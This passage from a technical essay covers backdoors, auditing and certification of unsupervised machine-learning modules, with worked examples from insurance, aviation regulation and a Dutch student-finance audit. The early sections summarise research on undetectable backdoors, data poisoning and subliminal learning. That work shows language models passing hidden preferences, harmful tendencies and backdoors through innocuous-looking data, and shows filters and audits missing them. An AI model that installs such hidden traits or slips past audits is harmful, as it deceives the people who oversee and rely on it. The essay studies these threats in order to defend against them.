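The theorems are about classifiers, but the version with random features tampers with the features, which the method chooses without labels. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working version. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the idea to the weights of networks with several layers. It proves that distinguishing a backdoored network from the same network with random noise added to its weights is as hard as detecting a pattern in sparse PCA.

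*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule for what counts as a trigger, and the rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training installs the rule in the model, then training can learn the rule from those examples. A defender with as many examples, each marked as triggering the backdoor or not, can run the same training and recover the rule. Training therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn.

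The defender must first obtain those examples, for instance by deliberate testing or after an incident. The proof also does not cover attackers who change the weights directly or choose the random numbers, as the company does in the bank example.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

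Their method builds on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. For example, a program might add whole numbers modulo n but give wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the technique picks a random number u and has the program calculate x + u, then y − u, and then the sum of the two results. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, since the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 3 × 15% = 45%. After many repetitions with different values of u, the most common result is almost certainly correct, even if the program always fails when given x and y directly.

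The same approach works for a model's predictions if the truth is close to a linear function of the inputs. Suppose the insurer wants to predict the cost of a claim that may contain a trigger. It picks two random points on a straight line through the claim and gets the model's prediction for each. If the model predicts $4,000 at a distance of 1 from the claim and $6,000 at a distance of 2, extrapolating back gives $2,000 for the claim itself, regardless of what the model would have predicted for it directly. The insurer repeats this with other points and takes the median. An attacker could corrupt most of these predictions only by making the model inaccurate on typical inputs, which an ordinary test would reveal.

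This method needs no labelled examples, but small errors can grow in proportion to the number of input features. It also requires the ground truth to have a simple, known form. Goldwasser and colleagues give versions for polynomials and for functions such as shallow decision trees, but real claim costs may not fit any of these. An encoder's representation has no ground truth, so the method could protect the insurer's cost predictions but not its anomaly scores.

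Other remedies work in fewer cases. The 2022 paper shows that some backdoors survive further training, and that adding noise to inputs works only if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes to them are. A customer can supply the random numbers used in training and demand proof that the training ran correctly, but this is much harder if the company hired to train the model also designs the training.

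### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Poisoned data can look harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used a language model that preferred owls (the teacher) to generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model (the student) on those numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

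*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) shows how this can happen in a small network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and a few extra outputs with no meaning. A teacher network learns to recognise digits. A student network with the same starting weights then learns to copy only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, and ends up recognising digits far better than chance.

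Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights during training, and J the matrix that describes how the extra outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's extra outputs have changed by roughly JΔ. When the student starts to copy them, its first step is roughly d = E[JᵀJ]Δ, where E is the average over the noise images. Therefore

Δ · d = E‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0,

so the first step can't lead away from the teacher. The argument depends on shared starting weights, which fits the finding that transfer between language models occurs mainly when teacher and student are the same model.

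Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the animal preferences in one open model, but *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that preferences for only some animals transferred in that model in the original tests. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. But *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that backdoors and learned skills can also transfer, including skills that no tested prompt could produce.

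### Can an audit catch the transfer?

Removing every mention of a trait from training data is not enough to keep a model from learning it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models trained on faithful paraphrases of ordinary text picked up the paraphrasing model's preference for dolphins. The preference rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to it and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested stronger filters, including a language model told what to look for. The filters caught standard poisoning attacks but only marginally reduced this kind of transfer.

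Madl argues that the right audit depends on which part of the model carries the trait. In the digit network, the auditor can measure the cosine of the angle between the student's first step and the teacher's change. Before training, this cosine predicted the amount of transfer with a rank correlation of 0.95.

The test was not reliable for language models. When Madl excluded a name from the training signal, the student's probability of producing that name still rose to 0.40 on average, because related words carried the preference. An auditor can find such a name after training by scanning for words that have become unusually likely. A tendency to agree with the user's false statements was harder to detect. It transferred at 63% of its strength in the teacher, and all four audits that Madl tried missed it, in two families of models.

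Methods that examine the data have had mixed results. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found no sign of the animal preference hidden in the data when it examined a model's internal activity on that data. The preference could be detected in the model's gradients, but only by someone who already knew what to look for. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that tracing a behaviour back to individual training examples is not a reliable way to filter the data.

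*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. Its method, SALVE, searches for a prompt that describes the data's hidden effect. In tests that diluted data for four animals with unrelated numbers, SALVE still named the animal whenever the data was strong enough to change the student model. It may be less useful for skills that are hard to put into a prompt. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) also reports some success, but only when the detecting model and the model it examined came from the same family. Its tests used small models given hidden intentions by a prompt, whereas a real audit would look for intentions instilled by training.

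### Choosing a defence

Records of where data came from limit the damage once somebody finds a problem. If the insurer learns that one repair shop filed false claims, it can remove all of that shop's claims and retrain. It can also limit the share of training data from any single source, as Kloft and Laskov's results suggest. This limit protects less if a fixed number of examples is enough to create a backdoor, as in the tests by Souly and colleagues. When a model generated the data, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests testing that model directly for unwanted traits.

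Filters take few resources to run and catch crude attacks, so they are worth using, but finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence of safety. Targeted repairs are also limited. For example, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method for removing a backdoor from a language model's weights, but the method works only after somebody has identified the trigger.

Robust estimators protect statistics such as a detector's centre. If 90 honest measurements are close to 0 and an attacker adds ten values of 1,000, dividing the data into ten batches of ten may put one false value in each batch. Every batch then has a mean of about 100, and so the median of those means is also about 100. But the median of each batch stays close to 0, and so does the average of the medians. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2024 that this mean of medians can tolerate outliers in most of the batches,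 with good accuracy if the honest data is symmetric. A robust average doesn't protect an encoder against a rare trigger, though, because the encoder can learn the trigger without changing its average behaviour.

Retraining from scratch on trusted data is the most thorough remedy, provided the developer also controls the code and the random numbers. But retraining a large encoder is expensive, and few organisations have enough trusted data. The insurer's investigators check only 3% of its claims, and those aren't representative, so it would also have to check a random sample of the rest.

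## Testing and verifying a module before deployment

A module trained entirely on trusted data can still have learned the wrong thing. Developers normally check a component against its specification, but an unsupervised module doesn't have one. They can check whether retraining gives similar results and whether small changes to an input leave the output unchanged. Neither check shows that the decisions are right. To test that, developers have to run the whole pipeline on labelled cases, which takes far more resources.

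### Training the module twice

A stability test repeats the training under slightly different conditions and compares the results. For clustering, the usual version has four steps:

1. Draw two random subsamples of the data, for example 80% each.
2. Cluster each subsample separately.
3. Compare how the two clusterings treat the records that appear in both.
4. Repeat many times and average.

The group numbers are arbitrary, so the comparison uses pairs of records. Let S be the number of pairs that both clusterings put in the same group, E the number expected by chance, and M the average number of pairs that each clustering puts together. The adjusted Rand index is

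(S − E) / (M − E),

which is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Suppose one run splits ten claims into two groups of five, and the next run moves one claim, leaving groups of four and six. Of the 45 possible pairs of claims, the first run groups 20 together, the second groups 21 together, and 16 are together in both. Chance alone would give 20 × 21 / 45, or about 9.3, pairs together in both runs. The adjusted Rand index is therefore (16 − 9.3) / (20.5 − 9.3), or 0.60, where 20.5 is the average of 20 and 21. An index of 0.60 looks poor, although only one of the ten claims moved. An insurer that prices by segment would learn more from the share of customers whose premium changes.

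A high stability index doesn't show that the number of clusters is right. Suppose the claims form three tight, equally large groups around $1,000, $2,000 and $10,000. With k = 2, k-means merges the $1,000 and $2,000 groups every time, so the result is stable. If the groups lie at $1,000, $5,500 and $10,000 instead, which neighbour the middle group joins depends on the random sample, so the result is unstable. Two is the wrong number of clusters in both cases. In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál proved that with enough data, stability depends only on whether the clustering objective has a single best solution.

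Developers can train several versions of an encoder or anomaly detector with different random seeds and compare the resulting decisions case by case, since overall accuracy can stay about the same even when many individual decisions change. Comparing the encoders' representations directly is less useful, because the representations of two equivalent encoders may differ by a rotation.

In Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to examine what happens when they replace data points, add noise, or change the random starting weights or the training settings.

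### Changing inputs on purpose

Metamorphic testing lets developers test a module without knowing the correct output for any input, as long as they know how its outputs for two related inputs should compare. The insurer could copy 1,000 old claims onto a new form and count how many cross the detector's threshold. Without any labelled defects, a factory could have run the same images through its old and new resizing methods and seen the anomaly scores fall before the update went live.

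An encoder that gives every claim the same representation would pass all such tests, so the tests also need to include changes that should affect the output. The insurer could take honest claims, duplicate a treatment on each bill, and check that the scores rise. Planting errors is an easy way to get labelled cases, but they cover only the kinds of fraud that somebody thought of, and real fraudsters try to make their claims look ordinary.

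EASA requires two sets of tests on the trained model. The first covers ordinary disturbances, such as sensor noise, throughout the range of conditions in which the model is meant to work. The second covers adverse conditions such as fog, inputs from outside that range, and inputs designed to make the model fail.

To find conditions the data misses, EASA suggests dividing the range into boxes and counting the data points in each. This quickly becomes demanding, since six parameters with ten intervals each give a million boxes. Issue 02 also warns that defining the range may be harder for unsupervised learning, because there are no labelled examples to help identify the relevant parameters.

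Engineers normally check how much of a conventional program their tests execute, but this standard measure, called coverage, is of little help for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

### How many labelled cases are enough

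An investigator can often establish whether a claim was fraudulent, so the developers can label a set of claims, run the whole pipeline on them, and count the wrong decisions. They can't check the representations in the same way, because nobody can say what the correct representation of a claim is.

Suppose the pipeline fails on a proportion p of cases. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, a clean test rules out any failure rate that would have produced a clean test less than 5% of the time. The limit is where

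(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. The required number of cases grows if the test finds any failures.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |

The insurer's investigators can open 3,000 files a month, so labelling 300,000 cases would take them more than eight years.

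Testing for missed fraud is harder still, because only fraudulent claims can reveal a miss. To show that the detector misses less than 1% of fraud, the insurer would need 300 fraudulent claims, and the detector would have to catch them all. Since 1% of claims are fraudulent, the insurer would have to investigate about 30,000 randomly chosen claims to find that many. Even measuring a miss rate of 20% to within five percentage points takes about 250 fraudulent claims, or 25,000 investigations. The claims that the detector has already flagged can't replace the random sample, because they contain none of the fraud it missed.

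The cases also have to be independent. Suppose a hospital tests a pipeline on 300 scans, ten from each of 30 patients, and results for the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. The scans then provide about as much information as 55 independent ones (300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). A test with no failures would support an upper limit of about 5.5% on the failure rate, instead of 1%.

Reusing a test set makes its results less reliable. A pipeline that fails on 1% of cases has a 5% chance of passing a 300-case test with no failures. If a team tries 20 such versions on the same cases, and the versions fail independently, there is roughly a 63% chance that at least one passes by luck. EASA warns that developers who change the data or the training after a test may need a new independent test set.

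Wrong labels can make a pipeline look less reliable than it is. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a perfect pipeline will appear to fail about three times in 300 cases.

A successful test also supports only one use of a module, under the conditions tested. If the insurer's fraud pipeline passes, the same encoder may still give poor cost predictions, so the cost model needs its own test. The amounts the insurer eventually pays provide the labels for that test at no extra cost.

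### What a proof about a network covers

Testing checks a network on one input at a time, whereas formal verification tries to prove that, for every input x in a region X, the output f(x) lies in a required set Y.

Take a tiny network that scores the gap between the billed cost b and the expected cost e of a treatment, both in thousands of dollars:

s = max(0, b − e) + max(0, e − b).

Each term is one neuron of a common type called a ReLU, which outputs zero instead of any negative value. Suppose b and e both lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and the developers want to prove that s never exceeds 0.3. A quick method bounds each neuron separately. Neither can exceed 0.2, so this method only proves that s is at most 0.4. A more careful method splits the problem into cases. If b is at least e, the second neuron outputs zero and s is b − e, which is at most 0.2. The same bound holds when e is larger, so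 s never exceeds 0.3.

Every additional ReLU can double the number of cases to check, so 50 ReLUs can produce about 10¹⁵ cases. Verification programs avoid checking most of them, but the problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every network.

When a property is false, a verifier can often find an input that violates it, and EASA suggests that developers add such inputs to the training data. EASA considers formal methods promising but, as of Issue 02, limited to local evaluations. A local proof might show that no small change to a particular claim can alter its score by more than a certain amount. Proofs for 1,000 claims cover only those claims and small changes to them.

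A proof also covers only the stated property. An encoder that gives every claim the same representation is provably robust, but useless. A proof that changing each pixel by up to 1% can't alter a diagnosis doesn't apply to a new tissue stain, which changes the pixels by more.

Properties are easier to write for insurance data because each column has a meaning. Developers might require that billing more hours for the same injury never lowers the anomaly score. The insurer's nearest-neighbour detector would probably violate this. If past claims for an injury were all for either two hours or ten, raising a claim from six hours to nine would bring it closer to the ten-hour claims and lower its score. Before deploying the detector, the insurer would learn from the failed proof that unusual and suspicious claims are different.

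Nobody has a formula that separates pictures of a pedestrian from all other arrangements of pixels, and the coordinates of a learned representation often have no meaning that people can interpret. The properties to verify must then come from some other source.

### Contracts with the rest of the system

Developers who can't specify a module's output may still know what the whole system must never do. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to an aircraft that taxis using a camera and must not leave the taxiway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line, and a controller uses these estimates to steer.

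The method first replaces the network with a stand-in that can output any sequence of estimates. An algorithm then finds the sequences that could make the controller steer the aircraft off the taxiway, and the contract forbids them. This is the weakest contract that guarantees safety, meaning that it accepts every network whose outputs would keep the aircraft on the taxiway. Because the analysis doesn't depend on the network's internals, a larger network doesn't make it harder.

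The same reasoning applies to an unsupervised encoder, although the taxiing network learned from labelled images. Suppose the insurer's finance department can accept a change of 0.5 in a predicted cost when the same claim arrives on a different form. If the cost model has a Lipschitz constant of 50, the contract can require that the claim's two representations be no more than 0.5/50, or 0.01, apart, which the encoder team can test without labels.

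The new assumption is that the developers have modelled the rest of the system correctly. If the real aircraft turns more slowly than the modelled one, the contract may permit estimates that send the plane off the taxiway. The insurer's contract covers only the cost model, so it wouldn't protect a marketing department that started using the representations without telling anyone.

Checking a contract may also require labels, even though the module was trained without them. If the contract limits how far an estimate may be from the aircraft's true position, testers can check that limit only on images for which the true position is known.

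### Generators and captions as substitutes for concepts

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2022) addresses a similar taxiing problem with a network that steers directly from camera images. Proving a property for all possible images is impractical, and most of those images are noise that no camera would record.

Katz and colleagues therefore trained a generator, a second network that produces a plausible runway image from the aircraft's position, its heading and a few extra numbers that account for other variation in the image. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network that takes a few numbers and returns a steering command, and existing verification programs can check such a network. They proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre.

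The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so it assumes that these include everything the camera will encounter. If the generator never produces glare on a wet runway, the proof doesn't cover it. Katz and colleagues provide a measure of how well the generated images cover a collection of real ones. This helps to compare generators, but it can't show that a generator misses a dangerous kind of image if the collection lacks that kind too.

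*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, published in 2024 by Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, uses CLIP to express properties in words. CLIP represents pictures and text in the same space, so its representation of the word "wheels" gives a direction associated with wheels. They fitted a map from the internal representation r of an image classifier to CLIP's representation of the same picture, approximately Mr + c, where M is a matrix and c a vector. If t₁ and t₂ are CLIP's representations of "wheels" and "ears", both scaled to length 1, then a picture shows wheels more strongly than ears when

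(Mr + c) · (t₁ − t₂) > 0.

A developer could require this of everything the classifier labels a truck. The condition is linear in r, which makes it much easier to check over a whole region than a condition on pixels. Mangal and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a classifier for ten types of object.

This method assumes that CLIP's representation of wheels matches the human concept, and that the map preserves that representation. The first assumption may fail because CLIP is sensitive to printed words, so a picture containing the word "wheels" might satisfy the property without showing any wheels. Labelled pictures can test both assumptions, but the result is then statistical evidence rather than a complete proof about what the pictures show.

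### Aviation's lower ceiling for unsupervised learning

EASA's *Concept Paper* shows how a safety regulator deals with these limits. The guidance isn't binding law, but it describes the evidence the agency expects from companies until formal rules exist.

The amount of evidence required depends on the consequences of failure. Each piece of software or hardware gets an item development assurance level (IDAL), which determines how rigorously its developers must build and check it. The table shows the four levels with safety consequences and the types of machine learning that EASA will initially accept at each.

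| IDAL | Worst effect of a failure | Supervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | No | No |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious or fatal injuries to a few people | No | No |
| C | Major, such as a significant loss of safety margin | Yes | No |
| D | Minor, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload | Yes | Yes |

Air traffic software has its own criticality scale, from 1 (most critical) to 4. EASA accepts supervised learning at levels 3 and 4 of this scale, but unsupervised learning only at level 4.

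Testing alone can't justify the higher levels. For large passenger aircraft, a catastrophic failure condition should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating that would take 3 billion hours of testing without such a failure. Certification therefore relies heavily on how developers specify, build and check their software. For conventional programs, developers trace the code back to written requirements. For trained models, EASA instead looks for evidence about the data, the training and the model's performance on new cases, an approach it calls learning assurance.

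Developers can train an unsupervised module without labelled data, but they still need labels to test it. Objective DM-02-UL in Issue 02 requires applicants to label the test data following written annotation rules. In safety-related applications, the test data must also share no data points with the training data.

EASA gives unsupervised learning the lower ceiling because some means of showing compliance are less mature. Its main example is Objective LM-04, which asks for a quantifiable bound on the gap between a model's error during development and its error in operation. One classical bound is

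gap < √[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n],

where n is the number of training examples, d (the VC dimension) measures the complexity of the type of model, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With d at 1 million and 100 million examples, the bound is about 23 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 124 billion examples.

EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks, including supervised ones. It suggests using a large test set instead, which gives a bound that doesn't depend on the model's complexity. An unsupervised model's error during training is something like the distance to a cluster centre, and even a tight bound on that distance would not limit the number of wrong decisions. EASA also expects applicants to find it harder to set some training requirements in advance for such models.

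One option in Issue 02 is to label the data, train a supervised model that mirrors the unsupervised one, and use the supervised model as evidence that some objectives are met. This could help when the unsupervised model is hard to analyse. But the applicant would need to show that the two models agree wherever it matters, and a company that has labelled all its data might do better to deploy the supervised model instead.

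The lower ceiling is open to challenge because a labelled test is equally informative for both kinds of model. If either makes no mistakes on 300 independent cases, its failure rate is probably below 1%. The ceiling makes more sense at higher levels, where the case for approval must also include evidence from training. It is better justified for a standalone anomaly detector than for a self-supervised encoder that feeds a supervised classifier, because labels shape the classifier's final decision. Issue 02 recognises that the boundary between the two kinds of learning is soft, so a company that combines them would probably have to agree with EASA on which ceiling applies.

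### Proposals since 2024

EASA has since started to turn its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it says sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers both supervised and unsupervised learning, and that a second proposal will apply the framework to the rules for individual areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards domain-specific requirements.

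EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the *Concept Paper* in June 2026 for comment until August 12. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also covers systems that operate with a person supervising remotely or with nobody present. Issue 02 covered only systems that assist people or work with them under full human oversight.

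The official summaries of the two proposals do not mention the level D ceiling for unsupervised learning. Neither does the overview that EASA (2026) gave to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, in which the agency committed only to assurance in proportion to risk. A proposed rule can cover unsupervised learning without accepting it at level C. Since nothing in these summaries indicates that EASA has lifted the ceiling, companies should plan as if it still applies.

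Issue 02 doesn't allow developers to lower the assurance level of an item within a machine-learning component. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that Proposed Issue 03 would also allow a reduction of one level for systems that make operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. If this applied to unsupervised learning, some functions that would normally require level C could qualify at level D, even if the ceiling stays.

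The September overview also describes a different treatment for AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. An unsupervised program that suggests which maintenance records to read could be exempt if engineers read all the records anyway. If they read only the ones it suggests, they are relying on the program not to miss anything.

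Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describe EASA's initial policy as limited to supervised learning. That limit is stricter than Issue 02, which accepts unsupervised learning at level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues also contrast EASA, which writes general guidance first, with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which starts from individual projects.

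One such project is a small neural network from Collins that recommends cruising altitudes in place of a slower conventional algorithm. The company chose a level D function, in which the pilot makes the decision, so that it could work out with the FAA what evidence a neural network needs. The conventional algorithm can provide reference answers for any number of test cases, so the network is far easier to test than an anomaly detector with no known answers.

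A handbook from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS, 2024) also covers both supervised and unsupervised learning. ECSS handbooks are advisory, unlike its standards, which set requirements that customers can write into contracts. The handbook's coverage of unsupervised methods therefore doesn't approve them for any particular level of risk, and spacecraft developers still have to agree with their customer on how much evidence a module needs.

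## Auditing with tools that are themselves unsupervised

Labelled tests give the best evidence about a pipeline, but labels are expensive and sometimes unobtainable. Privacy law may stop an auditor from learning people's ethnicity, and there may be no known right answer to a question that a language model is asked. Audit tools that need no labels are therefore attractive. They can search every record or every part of a network, and may find faults that nobody thought to test for.

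An unsupervised auditing tool has the same weakness as the module it examines. Many groupings and features fit unlabelled data equally well, so the tool's output depends partly on its distance measure, training objective or random seed. If an audit finds no badly treated group, the module may be fair, or the tool may have grouped people in a way that hides unfair treatment.

### Searching for students with unusual risk scores

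From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency DUO used an algorithm to help choose which students to investigate. DUO wanted to catch students who received a grant for living away from their parents but lived at home. The algorithm gave each student a score from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address, and a score of 60 or more counted as high risk. The algorithm was a simple set of rules, but the auditors' tool was unsupervised.

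Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested whether clustering could find the students whom the algorithm treated differently, without using data on their origins. They had records of 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019. Their tool works as follows:

1. Put all students in one cluster.
2. For each cluster, compute the standard deviation of the outcome under audit, which here is 1 for a high-risk rating and 0 otherwise.
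3. Split the cluster with the largest standard deviation in two, using k-modes. This version of k-means measures the distance between two students by the number of characteristics on which they differ.
4. Repeat until the clusters reach a minimum size.
5. Check the differences between clusters on students whom the clustering never used.

If a share p of a cluster is rated high-risk, the standard deviation of the ratings is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when p is one half. The tool therefore keeps splitting the clusters with the most mixed ratings.

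The last step matters because a search through many groups will find some unusual ones by chance. Holstege and colleagues set aside data on 20% of the students for testing and recommend a stricter threshold when running several tests.

The table shows the three clusters that the tool found among 214,599 students from 2014. The last column is an estimate.

| Typical students | Number | Rated high-risk | Non-European migration background |
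|---|---|---|---|
| At university, aged 19–20, far from parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| In higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| In vocational education, aged 15–18 or 25–50, closer to parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The clusters match a disparity that an earlier audit found in 2023 using figures from the national statistics office. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation.

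### What the clusters added

This success is less impressive than it looks in the table, because the clustering used the same three characteristics as the algorithm. The rules gave higher scores to vocational students and to those living near their parents, so anyone with a copy of the rules could have predicted that a cluster of such students would have many high-risk ratings. The tool would add more in an audit of a trained model with hundreds of inputs, but the result would also depend more on which inputs the auditor chose for the clustering.

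The cluster of vocational students contained no evidence about their origins. The auditors connected it with migration using figures from the statistics office, which gave the share of students with a non-European background for each combination of education, age and distance.

The clusters also identify the people affected only roughly. According to the figures in the table, only about 35% of the students with a non-European background were in the cluster with the most high-risk ratings. If background made no difference within a cluster, the algorithm would have rated about 28% of students with a non-European background as high-risk, compared with 18% of the others. That disparity is serious but much smaller than the gap between 50% and 3%.

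Even an accurate measure of the disparity wouldn't show whether it was unlawful, because EU law can allow indirect discrimination if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. DUO had checked the true living situation of only 3,179 students, so the auditors compared how often the algorithm flagged each group rather than how often it was wrong. Holstege and colleagues accept that their tool can't establish prohibited discrimination on its own, and offer it as a starting point for human experts.

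Auditing tools that set a minimum cluster size can also miss small groups. The auditors considered minimums from 5,000 to 30,000 students. If the hypothetical insurer's detector flagged all 100 of its recent immigrants, a tool with a minimum of 5,000 would group them with thousands of other customers, and they would barely change the cluster's average.

### A search for what a language model treats as true

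Some audits examine what happens inside a model. Suppose the insurer's language model summarises a self-contradictory claim letter as consistent. An auditor may want to know whether the model failed to detect the contradiction or detected it and left it out of the summary, but there are no labels for what a model has detected.

In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) for this purpose. It starts from the idea that if a model represents truth, it probably does so in a way that follows the laws of probability, so a statement and its negation should get probabilities that add up to 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, describe the procedure:

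1. Turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻).
2. Run both through the language model and record its activations, the numbers that one of its layers computes.
3. Normalise the two sets of activations separately, which removes most of the difference caused by the words "Yes" and "No" themselves.
4. Train a probe p, a small model that converts activations into a probability between 0 and 1, to minimise

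   Σᵢ { [p(xᵢ⁺) − (1 − p(xᵢ⁻))]² + min(p(xᵢ⁺), p(xᵢ⁻))² }.

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from always outputting 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No" give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 for both gives 0.25.

Even a perfect probe only sorts the questions into two groups. Burns and colleagues assume someone can then tell which group contains the true answers, so the method needs a little outside information.

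### Why other features pass the same test

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can minimize the loss without detecting truth. For any yes-or-no property h of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, a probe can output p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is zero. The second is also zero, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A probe that detects only the letter z can therefore achieve the lowest possible loss.

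A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Any probe can be changed to match any other way of sorting the questions without changing its loss. Wherever the two disagree, subtracting both probabilities from 1 turns 0.9 and 0.2, for example, into 0.1 and 0.8. Their sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, which is still 0.1 away from 1. The loss stays exactly the same because Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected version that treats high and low probabilities alike.

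The theorems don't rule out CCS working in practice. A real probe is a simple function of the activations, so it can't represent every property, and training might happen to favour truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested CCS along with two standard methods, k-means and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data varies most. They ran each method with 50 random seeds.

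In the main tests, Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, processed film reviews, and the methods had to recover whether each review was positive. All did well with ordinary prompts. When the team added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the prompts by the added word, and many CCS probes did so perfectly.

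In a more realistic version, the prompt described an expert called Alice and gave her opinion of each review. The methods recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's own sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically. In a third test, on classifying texts by topic, the prompt described Alice's general attitude without stating her answer for each text. Almost half of the CCS probes still gave her answer for texts about companies, although they did fairly well on other topics.

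CCS also made much the same predictions as PCA, and earlier work had found a PCA-based method to be 97–98% as effective as CCS. So CCS's effectiveness probably comes mostly from the pairing of "Yes" and "No" texts, and the rule about probabilities adds little.

These prompts are contrived, but claim files are full of opinions from claimants, doctors and repair shops. A probe that seemed to detect truth might be detecting what the most confident doctor had written. The auditor could check by testing the probe on files with known answers, but could instead use those answers to train an ordinary supervised probe.

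### Labels that predict one another

A newer method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), has a much better practical record. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by Wen and colleagues, describes a search for labels that are logically consistent and that a pretrained model can predict from one another. In simplified form, the search looks for labels y₁, …, yₙ with a high value of

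Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − a penalty for contradictions.

Suppose the examples are sums marked right or wrong. A model that has seen all the marks but one can usually predict the last if the marks are correct, but not if they are random. However, marks based on another clear rule, such as whether the answer is even, would also be predictable, so the outcome depends on which rule the pretrained model picks up most readily.

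This seems to work for broad human concepts. Wen and colleagues used ICM in training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, it scored about as well as a version trained with production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. A pretrained model's training data includes a great deal about correctness and helpfulness, but probably not a particular insurer's definition of a suspicious claim.

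*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods succeed. It treats coherence as a form of regularisation, a preference for simple explanations, with simplicity defined by the pretrained model. The paper proves that self-improvement works when the pretrained model is already a good approximation to the process that generated the data. It only conjectures about when coherence is enough without any labels. An auditor who relies on coherence therefore assumes that the model is roughly right, which is often what the audit was meant to establish.

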